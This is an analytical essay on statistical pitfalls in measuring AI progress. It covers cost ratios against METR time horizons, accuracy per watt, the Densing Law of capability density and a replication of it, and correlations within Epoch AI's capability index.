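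For a single model, counting the cost of failed attempts can reverse the trend in relative cost with task length. Suppose each attempt costs 3 per cent of human pay for the task, whatever its length, and the model succeeds on 80 per cent of tasks a quarter as long as its horizon and 20 per cent of tasks four times as long as its horizon. The cost-of-pass then rises from 3.75 per cent of human pay on the shorter tasks to 15 per cent on the longer ones.

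Leaving out failures affects comparisons *between* models much less. Each model succeeds about half the time at its own 50% horizon, so including failures roughly doubles every cost ratio if a failure costs as much as a success. In the reply's data, including failures raised the ratios of o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed attempts were expensive, but it didn't create an upward trend.

Someone also has to check the model's work. When Kwa and colleagues had models fix problems in METR's own code, the code's maintainers spent an average of 3.5 minutes judging each attempt. At $120 an hour, that costs $7, almost twice the $3.60 that a model costs on a one-hour task at a ratio of 3 per cent. If every review took 3.5 minutes, adding its cost would raise the ratio to about 9 per cent for a one-hour task and 73 per cent for a five-minute one. In practice, harder problems took longer to review,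 so the gap between those two ratios would be smaller.

The ratio also depends on which human does the task. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers on these problems. At the same wage, a model that costs 3 per cent as much as a contractor would therefore cost 15 to 54 per cent as much as a maintainer. A company with experienced staff may save much less than the comparison with contractors suggests, at least on code its staff know well.

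### Plotting cost against length

Plotting AI cost directly against task length makes the four results easier to compare.

| Result | Cost against length | Effect of errors in human time |
|---|---|---|
| Ord: hourly cost rises with horizon | rises more than in proportion | would hide the rise |
| Redwood Research: flat ratio across models | rises in proportion | could hide a rising ratio |
| Redwood Research: ratio falls within each model | rises less than in proportion, if at all | would exaggerate the fall |
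| Redwood Research: similar growth under caps | not tested, because the cap rises with length | a recorded time that is too long loosens the cap |

METR's chart for GPT-5 is close to this, with dollars on one axis and task length on the other. A later version, for GPT-5.1-Codex, covers more models and counts tokens instead of dollars. There, OpenAI's reasoning models are nearer to the others, which supports Ord's suspicion that the prices for those models were too high. But each point on these charts is a horizon fitted to many tasks. A direct test would plot the cost of running a model on each task against the time the task takes a person, and mark the tasks the model failed.

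Even then, errors in human time would flatten the line. If errors made up a sixth of the variance in measured human time, a true slope of 1 would appear as about 0.83. The same distortion turns a flat cost ratio into a slope of −0.17. Where METR has timed more than one person on a task, an analyst charting the cost ratio could keep the errors on the two axes independent by using one person's time for the task length and another's to calculate the pay.

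Comparing models on tasks of the same length avoids the coupling, because human pay is then the same for every model. It can also give a different answer from comparing models at their own horizons. Suppose an old model does one-hour tasks for $5, and a new one does them for $1 and also does eight-hour tasks for $80. The hourly cost at the horizon has doubled from $5 to $10, even though the new model is cheaper on every task the old one could do. Ord made a similar point to Greenblatt, noting that sweet spots and saturation points can become more expensive even when a new model's curve is better throughout.

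Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues, against a related essay by Ord, that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast. If so, a task that is too expensive for AI when a model first manages it may become affordable soon afterwards. Ord also expects a delay before such tasks become affordable, and the length of that delay is what matters for forecasts.

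### Comparing people and models by money spent

METR has since developed a measure that doesn't divide by human time, called the *expenditure horizon*. METR (2026) defines it as the budget at which a model and a person would make equal progress on a problem, which is where the cost ratio reaches 1. On Ord's reading of the earlier chart, GPT-5 reached that point at about $240, when its hourly cost matched the engineer's $120.

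METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Interviews with two leading contributors suggested that each 1 per cent gain in speed took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then ran AI agents from a well-optimized starting point, plotted their progress against spending, and estimated expenditure horizons of $0 to $3,000.

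The vertical axis here is the speed of a training run, so neither axis of the agents' curves depends on human time. If METR's estimate of the cost of human work is wrong by a factor of two, correcting it would change the slope of the human line, and therefore every expenditure horizon, but not the agents' curves. METR expects the ranking of the models to stay the same despite such errors.

According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, each run had a $10,000 budget, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5 per cent faster. A person would have charged about $3,750 for the same improvement. If the run used its whole budget, it cost about 2.7 times as much as human labour, a ratio roughly 90 times the 3 per cent in Redwood Research's reply.

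Part of the difference is that METR included the cost of experiments, which made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs. Without experiments, the ratio would be about 30 to 80 per cent, still far above 3 per cent. The agents were also looking for improvements not found in dozens of earlier records, whereas the reply counted only tasks the models had solved. A cost ratio from one kind of work may therefore be a poor guide to another. METR's test also left out Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and other models that were newer at the time, so its dollar figures probably understate what the best agents can do now.

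## Capability per parameter, per dollar and per watt

Some comparisons of AI systems divide a test score by dollars, watts or parameters to measure capability per unit of resource. Scores on a given test usually vary by a factor of two or three, while the amount of the resource can vary by a factor of a thousand, so differences in the ratio mostly reflect differences in the resource.

### Score per dollar against dollars

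Suppose the cheapest model on a benchmark costs $0.10 to run and gets 45 per cent of the questions right, and the most expensive costs $100 and gets 90 per cent. Score per dollar falls from 450 points to 0.9. When score per dollar is plotted against cost on logarithmic axes, the slope between the two models is −0.9. If both models had the same score, it would be −1 (the null slope), so doubling the score changes the slope by only 0.1.

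The ranges of score and cost largely determine the slope. If every score lies between 45 and 90 per cent and cost rises a thousandfold, the slope between the cheapest and the most expensive model must be between −1.1 and −0.9. The line will also seem to fit very well. If one standard deviation of cost is a factor of ten, and scores scatter by about 25 per cent around a line of log score against log cost with slope 0.1, cost accounts for half the variance in log score but 99 per cent of the variance in log score per dollar.

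Such a chart mostly ranks models by how cheap they are. A model that cost a tenth of a cent and got 5 per cent of the questions right would score 5,000 points per dollar, far more than either of the others.

### Accuracy per watt

In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) divide the share of queries a model answers correctly by the average power its chip draws. They used about a million chat and reasoning queries to test models small enough to run on a personal computer, and paired a leading model from each year with a leading chip. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

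| Year | Model and chip | Accuracy | Accuracy per watt | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral-8x7B, Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.00079 | 293 W |
| 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B, RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.00180 | 271 W |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B, Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.00418 | 171 W |

Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold in two years. The year isn't calculated from accuracy or power, so the axes share no variable and the null slope is zero. Plotting accuracy per watt against power for the same three systems would put power on both axes, giving a null slope of −1 on log-log axes. The measured slope would be steeper, about −2.6, because the later systems were more accurate and drew less power. That wouldn't show that low power makes a model accurate, since both changed with the year.

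Saad-Falcon and colleagues split the gain in accuracy per watt into a factor of 3.1 from better models and 1.7 from better hardware. These factors are just the 3.1-fold rise in accuracy and the 1.7-fold fall in power. Dividing accuracy by the energy used per query instead gives a total gain of 18-fold, with 3.1 from models and 5.9 from hardware, because newer chips also finish sooner. Models therefore contribute more than hardware to the gain per watt but less to the gain per joule, even though the rise in accuracy is the same. Power matters more when a laptop might overheat, and energy matters more for battery life.

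Comparisons between chips depend even more on the divisor. Running the same models, Nvidia's B200 had 1.4 times the accuracy per watt of Apple's M4 Max. Since a model gives much the same answers on either chip, this ratio mainly compares their power draw. For any one model run on several chips, a log-log plot of accuracy per watt against watts would have a slope of almost exactly −1.

Accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent, so better models can raise the 2025 figure by at most another factor of 1.4. Cutting power can raise it with no such limit. A phone that drew 12 watts and guessed at random on ten-option questions would have an accuracy per watt of 0.0083, twice that of the best system in the table.

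### The price of a fixed score

Another approach is to hold the score fixed and track the price of reaching it. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) does this for models that outperform GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in December 2022. By August 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash cost $0.075, about 267 times less, so the price halved roughly every 2.6 months.

Here the vertical axis is price and the horizontal axis is date. The score is used only to select which models go on the chart, which excludes cheap models that perform poorly. The axes share no variable, so a downward trend shows an actual fall in price.

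The rate at which prices are falling is less certain than the direction. The line joins the cheapest models so far, so its total fall depends only on the first and last prices. If GPT-3.5 had started at $10, the halving time would be about 3 months. Prices also reflect profit margins and the software that runs the models. Prices have fallen faster than capability per parameter has grown, and Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the difference to better software. The price of an answer also depends on its length, so at the same price per token, a model that writes ten times as much costs ten times as much per question.

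### How to measure capability density

Xiao and colleagues mainly study *capability density*, which is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match a model's score, divided by the number that model actually has. A 4-billion-parameter model that matches the score of a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

To get a reference curve, they trained six small models, with 5 million to 828 million parameters, on varying amounts of text. They measured how badly each predicted the correct answers to test questions. To this loss they fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for N parameters and D training tokens, without its constant term:

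L = aN^−α + bD^−β

Models this small mostly guess at random, so their scores say little. Xiao and colleagues therefore used larger, well-trained models to fit a second curve, a sigmoid that converts loss into score:

S = c / (1 + e^(−γ(L − l))) + d

To find a model's density, they read both curves backwards. The second turns the model's score S into a loss L, and the first turns that loss into an effective size, with D fixed at D₀, 1 trillion tokens:

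effective size = ((L − bD₀^−β) / a)^(−1/α)

Dividing by the actual parameter count gives the density.

Like Epoch AI's imputed compute, effective size is the score in different units. The conversion is least reliable where the sigmoid flattens. Near 90 per cent of the curve's range, one extra percentage point changes the estimated loss 2.8 times as much as it does in the middle. An effective size of 12 billion parameters is also more than 14 times the size of the largest model used to fit the first curve.

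Xiao and colleagues calculated densities for 29 open models from five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. They used only base models, before any training to follow instructions. Llama 1, released in February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B reached about 3 the next year. They then fitted a line to the record densities:

ln(highest density so far) = A × days + B

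The growth rate A was about 0.007, so the record doubled about every 3.3 months, a trend named the Densing Law. A version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 covers 51 models released up to April 2025 and puts the doubling time at 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

### Density against date and against size

The chart behind the Densing Law plots density against release date. Density is calculated from scores and parameter counts, neither of which determines the release date, so the axes share no variable and coupling can't explain the slope.

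The line is fitted to record-setting models, so luck can explain part of the rise. If 29 equally good models had densities that varied by chance by a factor of two (one standard deviation), the record would rise by about two doublings. The observed rise was about five doublings, so most of it probably isn't luck. But the r² of more than 0.9 is weak evidence of a law, because a series of records can't fall.

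Xiao and colleagues also report that density grew 50 per cent faster after the release of ChatGPT, with the doubling time falling from about 144 days to 95. This comparison uses only MMLU and goes back to GPT-3. Most open models older than Llama 1 couldn't achieve meaningful scores on the five benchmarks, and scores near chance fall on the flat lower end of the sigmoid, where small errors in the score cause large errors in estimated density. The earlier slope is therefore much less certain than the later one.

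Density is effective size divided by parameter count, so a chart of density against model size has parameter count on both axes. If b is the log-log slope of effective size on actual size, the slope of density is b − 1. This slope is −1 if larger models score no better than small ones, and 0 if scores rise with size as the reference curve predicts. When every model gets a nearly perfect score on a test, their effective sizes are about the same, so the smallest model has the highest density.

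Xiao and colleagues note that Llama-3.1-405B was one of the best open models but not one of the densest, and suggest that developers can't fully optimize the training of such large models. That explanation may be right, but dividing by 405 billion parameters makes a low density likely whenever b is below 1.

Changes in the mix of model sizes can also affect the trend over time. Suppose b is 0.8 and the typical new model shrinks from 70 billion parameters to 7 billion. Density rises by a factor of 10^0.2, or about 1.6, even if no model of any given size has improved. So a chart of density against date needs a check for changes in model size.

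Many developers make small models by pruning a larger one (removing some of its parameters) or by distillation (training a small model to imitate a large one). A smaller parameter count raises density unless the score falls, yet all but one of the compressed models that Xiao and colleagues examined were less dense than the originals. Their scores must have fallen by more than the reference curve predicts for the loss of size, so coupling can't explain their lower density.

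### More training data counts as density

The divisor includes parameters but not training tokens. Llama 1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, while the reference model is always trained on 1 trillion. A developer can therefore raise a model's density by training it on more tokens. Xiao and colleagues attribute the growth largely to more and better data.

The loss formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to the Chinchilla runs can be used to estimate roughly how much this matters. With their original constants, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens instead of 1 trillion, with no other change, would match a model of about 80 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens, giving it a density of about 10. With the constants from the 2024 refit, it would match one of about 23 billion, giving it a density of about 3. If the record-holders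 had used that much data, data quantity alone would account for between 1.5 and 3.3 of the five doublings.

Density can even be undefined for a large model. The loss of a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens can't fall below bD₀^−β, however many parameters it has. With the original Chinchilla constants, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens would have a loss below that limit, so no reference model would match it.

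Whether to leave out the training data depends on who is using the measure. Density is sensible for someone who runs a model, because they pay for its parameters each time they run it, while the developer has already paid for the training. But the developer used 15 times as much compute to train the 8-billion-parameter model, so its higher density doesn't mean that training methods improved. In the LessWrong post *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*, Sturgeon and Chan (2026) ask whether the Densing Law could simply result from developers using ever more compute to train small models. Based on the calculation, this could explain much of the law, though probably not all of it.

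### Separating size from date

Instead of dividing by the parameter count, one can put size and date into a regression as separate variables:

score = β₀ + β₁ × log₁₀(parameters) + β₂ × months

This method needs no reference models, uses every model instead of only the record-holders, and estimates the effect of size from the data. It also directly tests whether density doubles every 3.5 months. If it does, a model should score as well as one twice its size released 3.5 months earlier, so β₂ should equal β₁ × log₁₀(2) / 3.5.

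In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) ran this regression on a test of factual recall. The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, from the capital of Norway to the country that contains Tadekho Hill. Li dropped 89 questions that were ambiguous or had a wrong answer in the answer key, then scored 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026.

The predicted gain was 0.0129 a month on a scale from 0 to 1, but the actual gain was 0.0013, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.0004 to 0.0033. Taken at face value, the actual gain means that density for facts doubles about every 33 months. Even at the top of the interval, doubling would take 13 months. A tenfold increase in parameters had a much larger effect, adding about 0.14.

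Leaving size out of the regression raises the monthly gain to 0.0095. Most of the rise in scores comes from newer models being larger, though a chart of the scores against date would look like steady progress. The difference between the two coefficients implies that the geometric mean size of models in Li's sample grew almost fivefold a year.

None of the 93 open models whose sizes Li estimated stored facts nearly as densely as the Densing Law would require. The law describes the best models, whereas a regression describes typical ones, so the regression alone could not rule out the law for facts. But a doubling every 3.5 months would have raised the record density more than 600-fold over Li's period. When Li used the link between size and score to estimate the models' sizes, the largest overestimate was 7-fold, for Nemotron-70B.

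Li's explanation is that models have to store facts because they can't work them out. Earlier research put a model's capacity at about 2 to 4 bits per parameter, and storing an institution's founding year takes about 9 bits even if the model can guess the rough era. Better training can teach a small model to reason, but it can't fit in more founding years than the model's parameters can store.

The result depends on how parameters are counted. Counting only the active parameters of mixture-of-experts models raises the monthly gain to 0.0084, about two-thirds of the prediction. Li prefers total parameters because facts are stored across the whole model, and total size predicts these models' scores better (an r² of 0.67, compared with 0.41 for active parameters). Newer models are more often mixtures of experts, so counting active parameters makes them look small for their scores. The part of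 their scores that active size doesn't explain then appears in the regression as an effect of date, as can happen when an analyst controls for a poor measurement.

Refusals might also have hidden an improvement, since some newer models decline to answer questions that older ones would attempt. The current version of the test counts a refusal as a wrong answer. The first version deducted a point for a wrong answer but nothing for a refusal, which favours cautious models. The monthly change in that version was −0.0010, so neither scoring method produces a gain close to the prediction.

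### What the replication found

Sturgeon and Chan checked the first version of Li's paper, which covered 96 dated models, and found serious problems. Li's code set negative scores in each tier to zero, although the paper said it did not, and 131 of the 1,400 questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Li replied that an AI agent had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, and later revised the scoring and the questions.

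The finding about dates held when Sturgeon and Chan repeated the regression with adjustments for each developer and model family, without the reasoning versions of models, without the open models that Li had used to sort questions into tiers, and with and without the floor at zero. The monthly change stayed within 0.004 of zero in every case, whereas the predicted change for that data set was 0.0117. A monthly gain of 0.004 would still mean a doubling roughly every 11 months, so these checks rule out the Densing Law's rate for facts but not a slower improvement.

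The problems did undermine another use of the test. Li had used the line in reverse to estimate the sizes of closed models from their scores, and put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturgeon and Chan's corrections lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, but they don't trust that figure either. Li's revised paper gives 4.7 trillion, with a range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Using such estimates to calculate the density of closed models would be a mistake, because both the effective size and the supposedly actual size would then be derived from test scores.

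### Skills other than recall

Li says the result falsifies the Densing Law. Sturgeon and Chan object that the law was never meant to cover recall of obscure facts, and that models of a given size have improved on other tests, often dramatically. Li also ran the same kind of regression on developers' published scores for four well-known benchmarks, and the results support Sturgeon and Chan.

The doubling time for density depends on both the monthly gains and how much model size helps. The last column shows how much size would have to help for density to double every 3.5 months. If size helps more than that, density is growing more slowly.

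| Test | Models | Points gained per month at fixed size | Points per tenfold size for a 3.5-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 1.99 | 23 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.82 | 9.5 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.58 | 6.7 |
| SimpleQA | 10 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| Li's factual questions | 100 | 0.13 | 1.5 |

On Li's questions, the actual effect of size is about 14 points, nearly ten times the figure in the last column. SimpleQA, another test of facts, also shows almost no gain at fixed size, though that result comes from only ten models. On GPQA Diamond, scores at a given size rose about 24 points a year, so density has clearly risen on that test, whether or not it doubles every 3.5 months.

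These figures have weaknesses that Li's own test avoids. Developers choose which scores to publish, and they publish mostly those of their larger models. They may also have trained their models on similar questions. Some of the gain on GPQA Diamond may also come from reasoning models, which use more computation per answer without having more parameters.

Xiao and colleagues suggest addressing this by redefining density as the ratio of effective to actual computation per answer. That would be fairer to models that answer briefly, but it would also put actual computation per answer in the denominator, so a plot of the new density against computation per answer would again have a null slope of −1.

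## Composite indices against their own components

A single benchmark covers a narrow range of difficulty, and the best models soon get nearly everything on it right. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model one number for its general capability. A chart of the index against one of those benchmarks uses that benchmark's scores on both axes.

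### How the index is calculated

The index uses item response theory, which education researchers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that puts models and benchmarks on one scale:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope, and σ is the logistic function. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The fit estimates C, D and α together from the scores alone, without using release dates or compute.

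The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The current fit covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Each model needs at least four scores.

The slope α determines how sharply a benchmark separates models. WeirdML (machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Raising the expected score from 20 to 80 per cent takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

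Benchmarks with steeper slopes therefore have more influence on the index. Suppose a model with a capability of 145.4 has taken only ARC-AGI and three other tests that each have WeirdML's slope and difficulty. If the four tests are equally noisy and the benchmarks' parameters stay fixed, scoring 10 percentage points higher on ARC-AGI by luck raises the model's index by about 1.3 points. This raises its expected ARC-AGI score by 7 percentage points, so on a chart of ARC-AGI against the index, the model appears 3 percentage points above the curve instead of 10. The same luck on one of the other tests would raise the expected score on that test by only 1 percentage point.

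Epoch AI publishes charts of this kind, with a curve for each benchmark drawn through the models' scores. They are useful for converting an index value into the score to expect on a particular test. But the scores lie closer to the curve than they would if the index came from other tests.

### The correlation between a test and its own average

The size of the effect is easiest to work out for a simple average. Suppose k tests have equal variances, which we can set to 1, and every pair has correlation r. The covariance of one test with the total is 1 + (k − 1)r, where the 1 is the test's covariance with itself. The variance of the total is k times that amount. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviation of the total gives the part-whole correlation, the correlation between an index and one of the components from which it was built:

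part-whole correlation = √[(1 + (k − 1)r) / k]

If the tests are unrelated, r is zero and this becomes 1/√k. Leaving the test out of the total removes its covariance with itself:

corrected correlation = r × √[(k − 1) / (1 + (k − 2)r)]

The corrected correlation is zero when r is zero. Averaging the components gives the same correlations as adding them, because dividing a total by k changes only its scale.

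Epoch AI calculated correlations within a set of benchmarks in which every pair had at least five models in common. (It gives the number of benchmarks as both 17 and 15, but the difference hardly matters here.) The median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73. The median correlation between a benchmark and the index was 0.90, with a range from 0.46 to 0.96. Epoch AI says strong correlations with the index are expected because all of these benchmarks are inputs to it.

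The table applies the two formulas to averages of different sizes.

| Tests in the average | Unrelated tests, included | Tests correlated at 0.73, included | Tests correlated at 0.73, left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| 17 | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| 59 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

With 17 tests, including a test in the index raises their correlation only from 0.84 to 0.86. The index correlates well with its components mainly because the components correlate well with one another.

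But few models have scores on every test. The version of the index that Ho and colleagues described had 1,324 scores for 179 models, or about seven each, so the row for seven tests may be more realistic. In that row, including a benchmark in the index raises its correlation with the index from 0.83 to 0.88. The increase is still a small part of the total correlation, though it would matter to someone ranking benchmarks by how well they track the index.

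Including a benchmark in a composite index raises its correlation with the index more when it has little in common with the other benchmarks. If 16 tests correlate with one another at 0.73 and a seventeenth correlates with the total of all 17 at 0.46, its correlation with the total of the other 16 is about 0.40.

These figures are approximate because the index gives steep benchmarks more weight and accounts for difficulty, while the formulas treat it as a simple average. The formulas also assume that every pair of tests has the same correlation. Finally, they apply to ordinary correlations, while Epoch AI used rank correlations, which compare only the order of the models. This last difference is small, since a rank correlation of 0.73 corresponds to an ordinary one of about 0.75 when scores are normally distributed.

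An exact correction would refit the index without the benchmark and its close relatives, then plot the benchmark against the new index. The index includes two versions of OSWorld, a test of computer use, and two of ARC-AGI, so removing only one version would leave much the same skill on both axes. Ho and colleagues point out a related problem, that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding any new data.

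### Models released years apart

The range of release dates probably affects these correlations much more than a benchmark's inclusion in the index does. Epoch AI notes that the models with METR time horizons run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test will rank models that far apart in the same order. By contrast, Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, and different tests may well rank those models differently.

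This is confounding with date rather than coupling. If a fraction d of the variance in each test follows the same trend over time, and models of the same age have correlation w, then

overall correlation = d + (1 − d) × w

If d is 0.6, a correlation of only about 0.33 among models of the same age is enough to produce an overall correlation of 0.73. The 0.33 is the relevant correlation for someone choosing between two models released in the same month.

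Including a test in the composite also matters more in that comparison. For 17 tests that correlate with one another at 0.33, the correlation between a test and the composite is 0.61 when the composite includes that test and 0.54 when it doesn't.

Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as maths or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. It takes the small gap as evidence of a common factor behind all the scores. That may be right, but scores would also correlate highly across categories if they all rose over time. The estimates are also noisy. A correlation of 0.73 measured on five models is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.98.

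### Testing a general factor against an outside measure

Statisticians often summarize a set of tests with its first principal component, the weighted sum that captures the most variance. Because the method chooses the weights to fit the data, the tests correlate with the component even if they are unrelated to each other. With 17 unrelated tests and 50 models, the typical correlation is nearly 0.4, compared with 0.24 for a simple average. Researchers who correlate a benchmark with a "general capability" component should therefore calculate the component without that benchmark.

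Ho and colleagues made one comparison that meets this condition. METR's time horizons were not among the 38 benchmarks in their version of the index, and no benchmark result was on both axes. They fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60 per cent of the models that had both measures, and checked it on the rest. The r² was 0.85.

Coupling therefore can't explain the fit, but release date could explain much of it, because the index and the horizons both rose steadily over the same years. Scores on GPQA Diamond alone gave an r² of 0.75. The median across the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62, so the full index did better than most single tests. SWE-bench Verified and LiveBench predicted horizons less accurately than guessing the average horizon for every model, even though SWE-bench Verified, like most of METR's tasks, consists of software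 problems.

Repeating this test with the current index would put METR's horizons on both axes, because they are now one of the index's 59 inputs. They would have to be removed from the index first.

The same study compared the actual scores on each benchmark with those the index predicted. The average r² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. Here the tests do overlap, because the predicted scores come from an index fitted to the actual ones. Ho and colleagues also ran a cross-validation, which predicts scores using a fit that excludes them, but they used it to compare two curve shapes.

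The errors that remain in these predictions are informative, and probably understated, because including a benchmark in the index tends to shrink them. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether models can work out where a photograph was taken. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI analysed nearly the same data and found a second component that fits this pattern, combining strong coding with weak vision and maths, which he named "Claudiness".

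### Indices for single subjects

Epoch AI also publishes indices for maths and software engineering. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, these take their benchmarks from the general index and keep its estimates of each benchmark's difficulty and slope. Epoch AI re-estimates only the models' capabilities, using scores from that index's subject.

A chart of the maths index against the general index has several of the same tests on both axes. If all the tests were unrelated and each index were a simple average, the correlation would be the square root of the fraction of the general index's tests that are also in the maths index. A subject index with a quarter of the general index's tests would correlate with it at 0.5.

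Epoch AI scales every subject index to rise at the same overall pace as its general index. It warns that the results therefore can't show whether models have improved faster in maths than in other subjects over the long run. The results can still show that a particular model is better at maths than its general score suggests.

### Four measures of acceleration

Shared data also matters when people cite several indicators that agree. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested four measures for a recent speed-up. It found a speed-up in the general index, METR's 50% time horizon on a log scale, and an index built from maths tests, but not in an index built from WeirdML.

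On the three that sped up, separate straight lines for reasoning models and the rest described progress best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

The four measures are not independent, as a comparison with the current list of inputs to the general index shows.

| Measures compared | Test results in common |
|---|---|
| General index and METR horizons | METR Time Horizons |
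| General index and maths index | MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, OTIS Mock AIME |
| General index and WeirdML index | WeirdML v2 |
| METR horizons, maths index and WeirdML index with one another | none |

METR's horizons were probably already part of the index when the report appeared. The list does not show when they were added, but Epoch AI named them among the inputs in a summary of its correlation results that was online by the next day.

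Only one of the 59 benchmarks overlaps with METR, too few to make the index accelerate alone. The maths tests could contribute more, because Epoch AI runs them itself on many models. If they made up a quarter of a simple average, and progress on them tripled while progress on everything else stayed the same, the average would rise 50 per cent faster. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that the index's growth increased in April 2024 from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, or by 85 per cent (interval 30 to 210 per cent). The maths tests might therefore account for a good part of the acceleration, but probably not all of it.

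Overlap doesn't force two measures to agree, either. WeirdML is in the general index, and the two still gave different answers.

The agreement between METR's horizons and the maths index is the most useful, since they share no tests. The general index adds less because it includes results from both. Epoch AI warns that all three measures concentrate on programming and maths, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models to do better. Work that is harder to check may not have sped up.

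Epoch AI scaled both the maths index and the general index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. Each index therefore rises by exactly 20 points between those two models, or about 18 points a year, whatever their benchmark scores. Similar growth in points per year over that period would only reflect this choice of scale. The ratio of later growth to earlier growth is still meaningful, because changing an index's units multiplies both by the same number.

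### Could the tests have caused the acceleration?

Two measures can also agree because their tests changed in similar ways, even if they share no tests. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that this could explain the acceleration in 2024. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as many new benchmarks for maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills at which those models excel. Adding such tests to an index gives more weight to the newest models' strengths, so scores rise faster even if the average rate of progress over a fixed set of skills has not changed.

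Lewis reran Epoch AI's public code and found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. METR's suite is similarly mixed, because it combines very short software tasks with longer ones from a different collection. The models' total scores began to rise faster at about the point where the models had finished the short tasks. On this account, WeirdML shows no acceleration because it is a single benchmark with a fairly shallow slope.

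Lewis calls the case far from conclusive. Steeper slopes alone wouldn't distort the general index, since the fit estimates a separate slope for each benchmark. The slopes of older benchmarks may also look shallow only because recent models score near the top of them. The explanation holds only if what the index measures has changed, and the slopes can't show whether it has.

For METR's horizons, the argument depends on how well one curve fits both kinds of task. The 50% horizon doesn't depend on how sharply the tasks separate models, but fitting one curve to both kinds can shift the estimate. Nguyen and Fithian found that the step from 3 minutes to 30 was unusually easy. This counts against the argument, because it would make progress look too fast in the GPT-4 period and hide some of a later acceleration.

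Epoch AI's checks don't settle the matter. Its report reached the same conclusions after preparing the data in four ways, but all four used the same scores, so a flaw in the tests would affect each of them. Ho and colleagues refitted their index 100 times with random sets of benchmarks removed, and 95 per cent of the growth rates were between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, compared with 0.55 for the full set. This shows that the overall growth rate doesn't depend on a few benchmarks, but the refits don't test for a change that affected most new benchmarks at once.

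They also compared benchmarks whose results AI companies had published with benchmarks the companies had ignored. Models' estimated capabilities were only 0.12 units higher on the first group, about a fifth of a year's progress, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is some evidence that companies did not inflate the index by training for particular tests. But both groups contained only benchmarks from 2024 or later, so the comparison can't show whether newer tests favour newer models.

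When Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting a speed-up on simulated histories with steady progress, it wrongly detected an acceleration in 38 per cent of them on average. In the real data, they found that growth had become 1.95 times as fast, just short of their threshold of 2.

A better test would give one fixed set of questions to models from well before and well after 2024. The WeirdML index comes closest, and a single straight line fits it best. But it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily miss a change. It also gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Older models that are still available could take more of the new tests, but many would score near zero on the hardest ones, and those scores would show little about how fast models had been improving.
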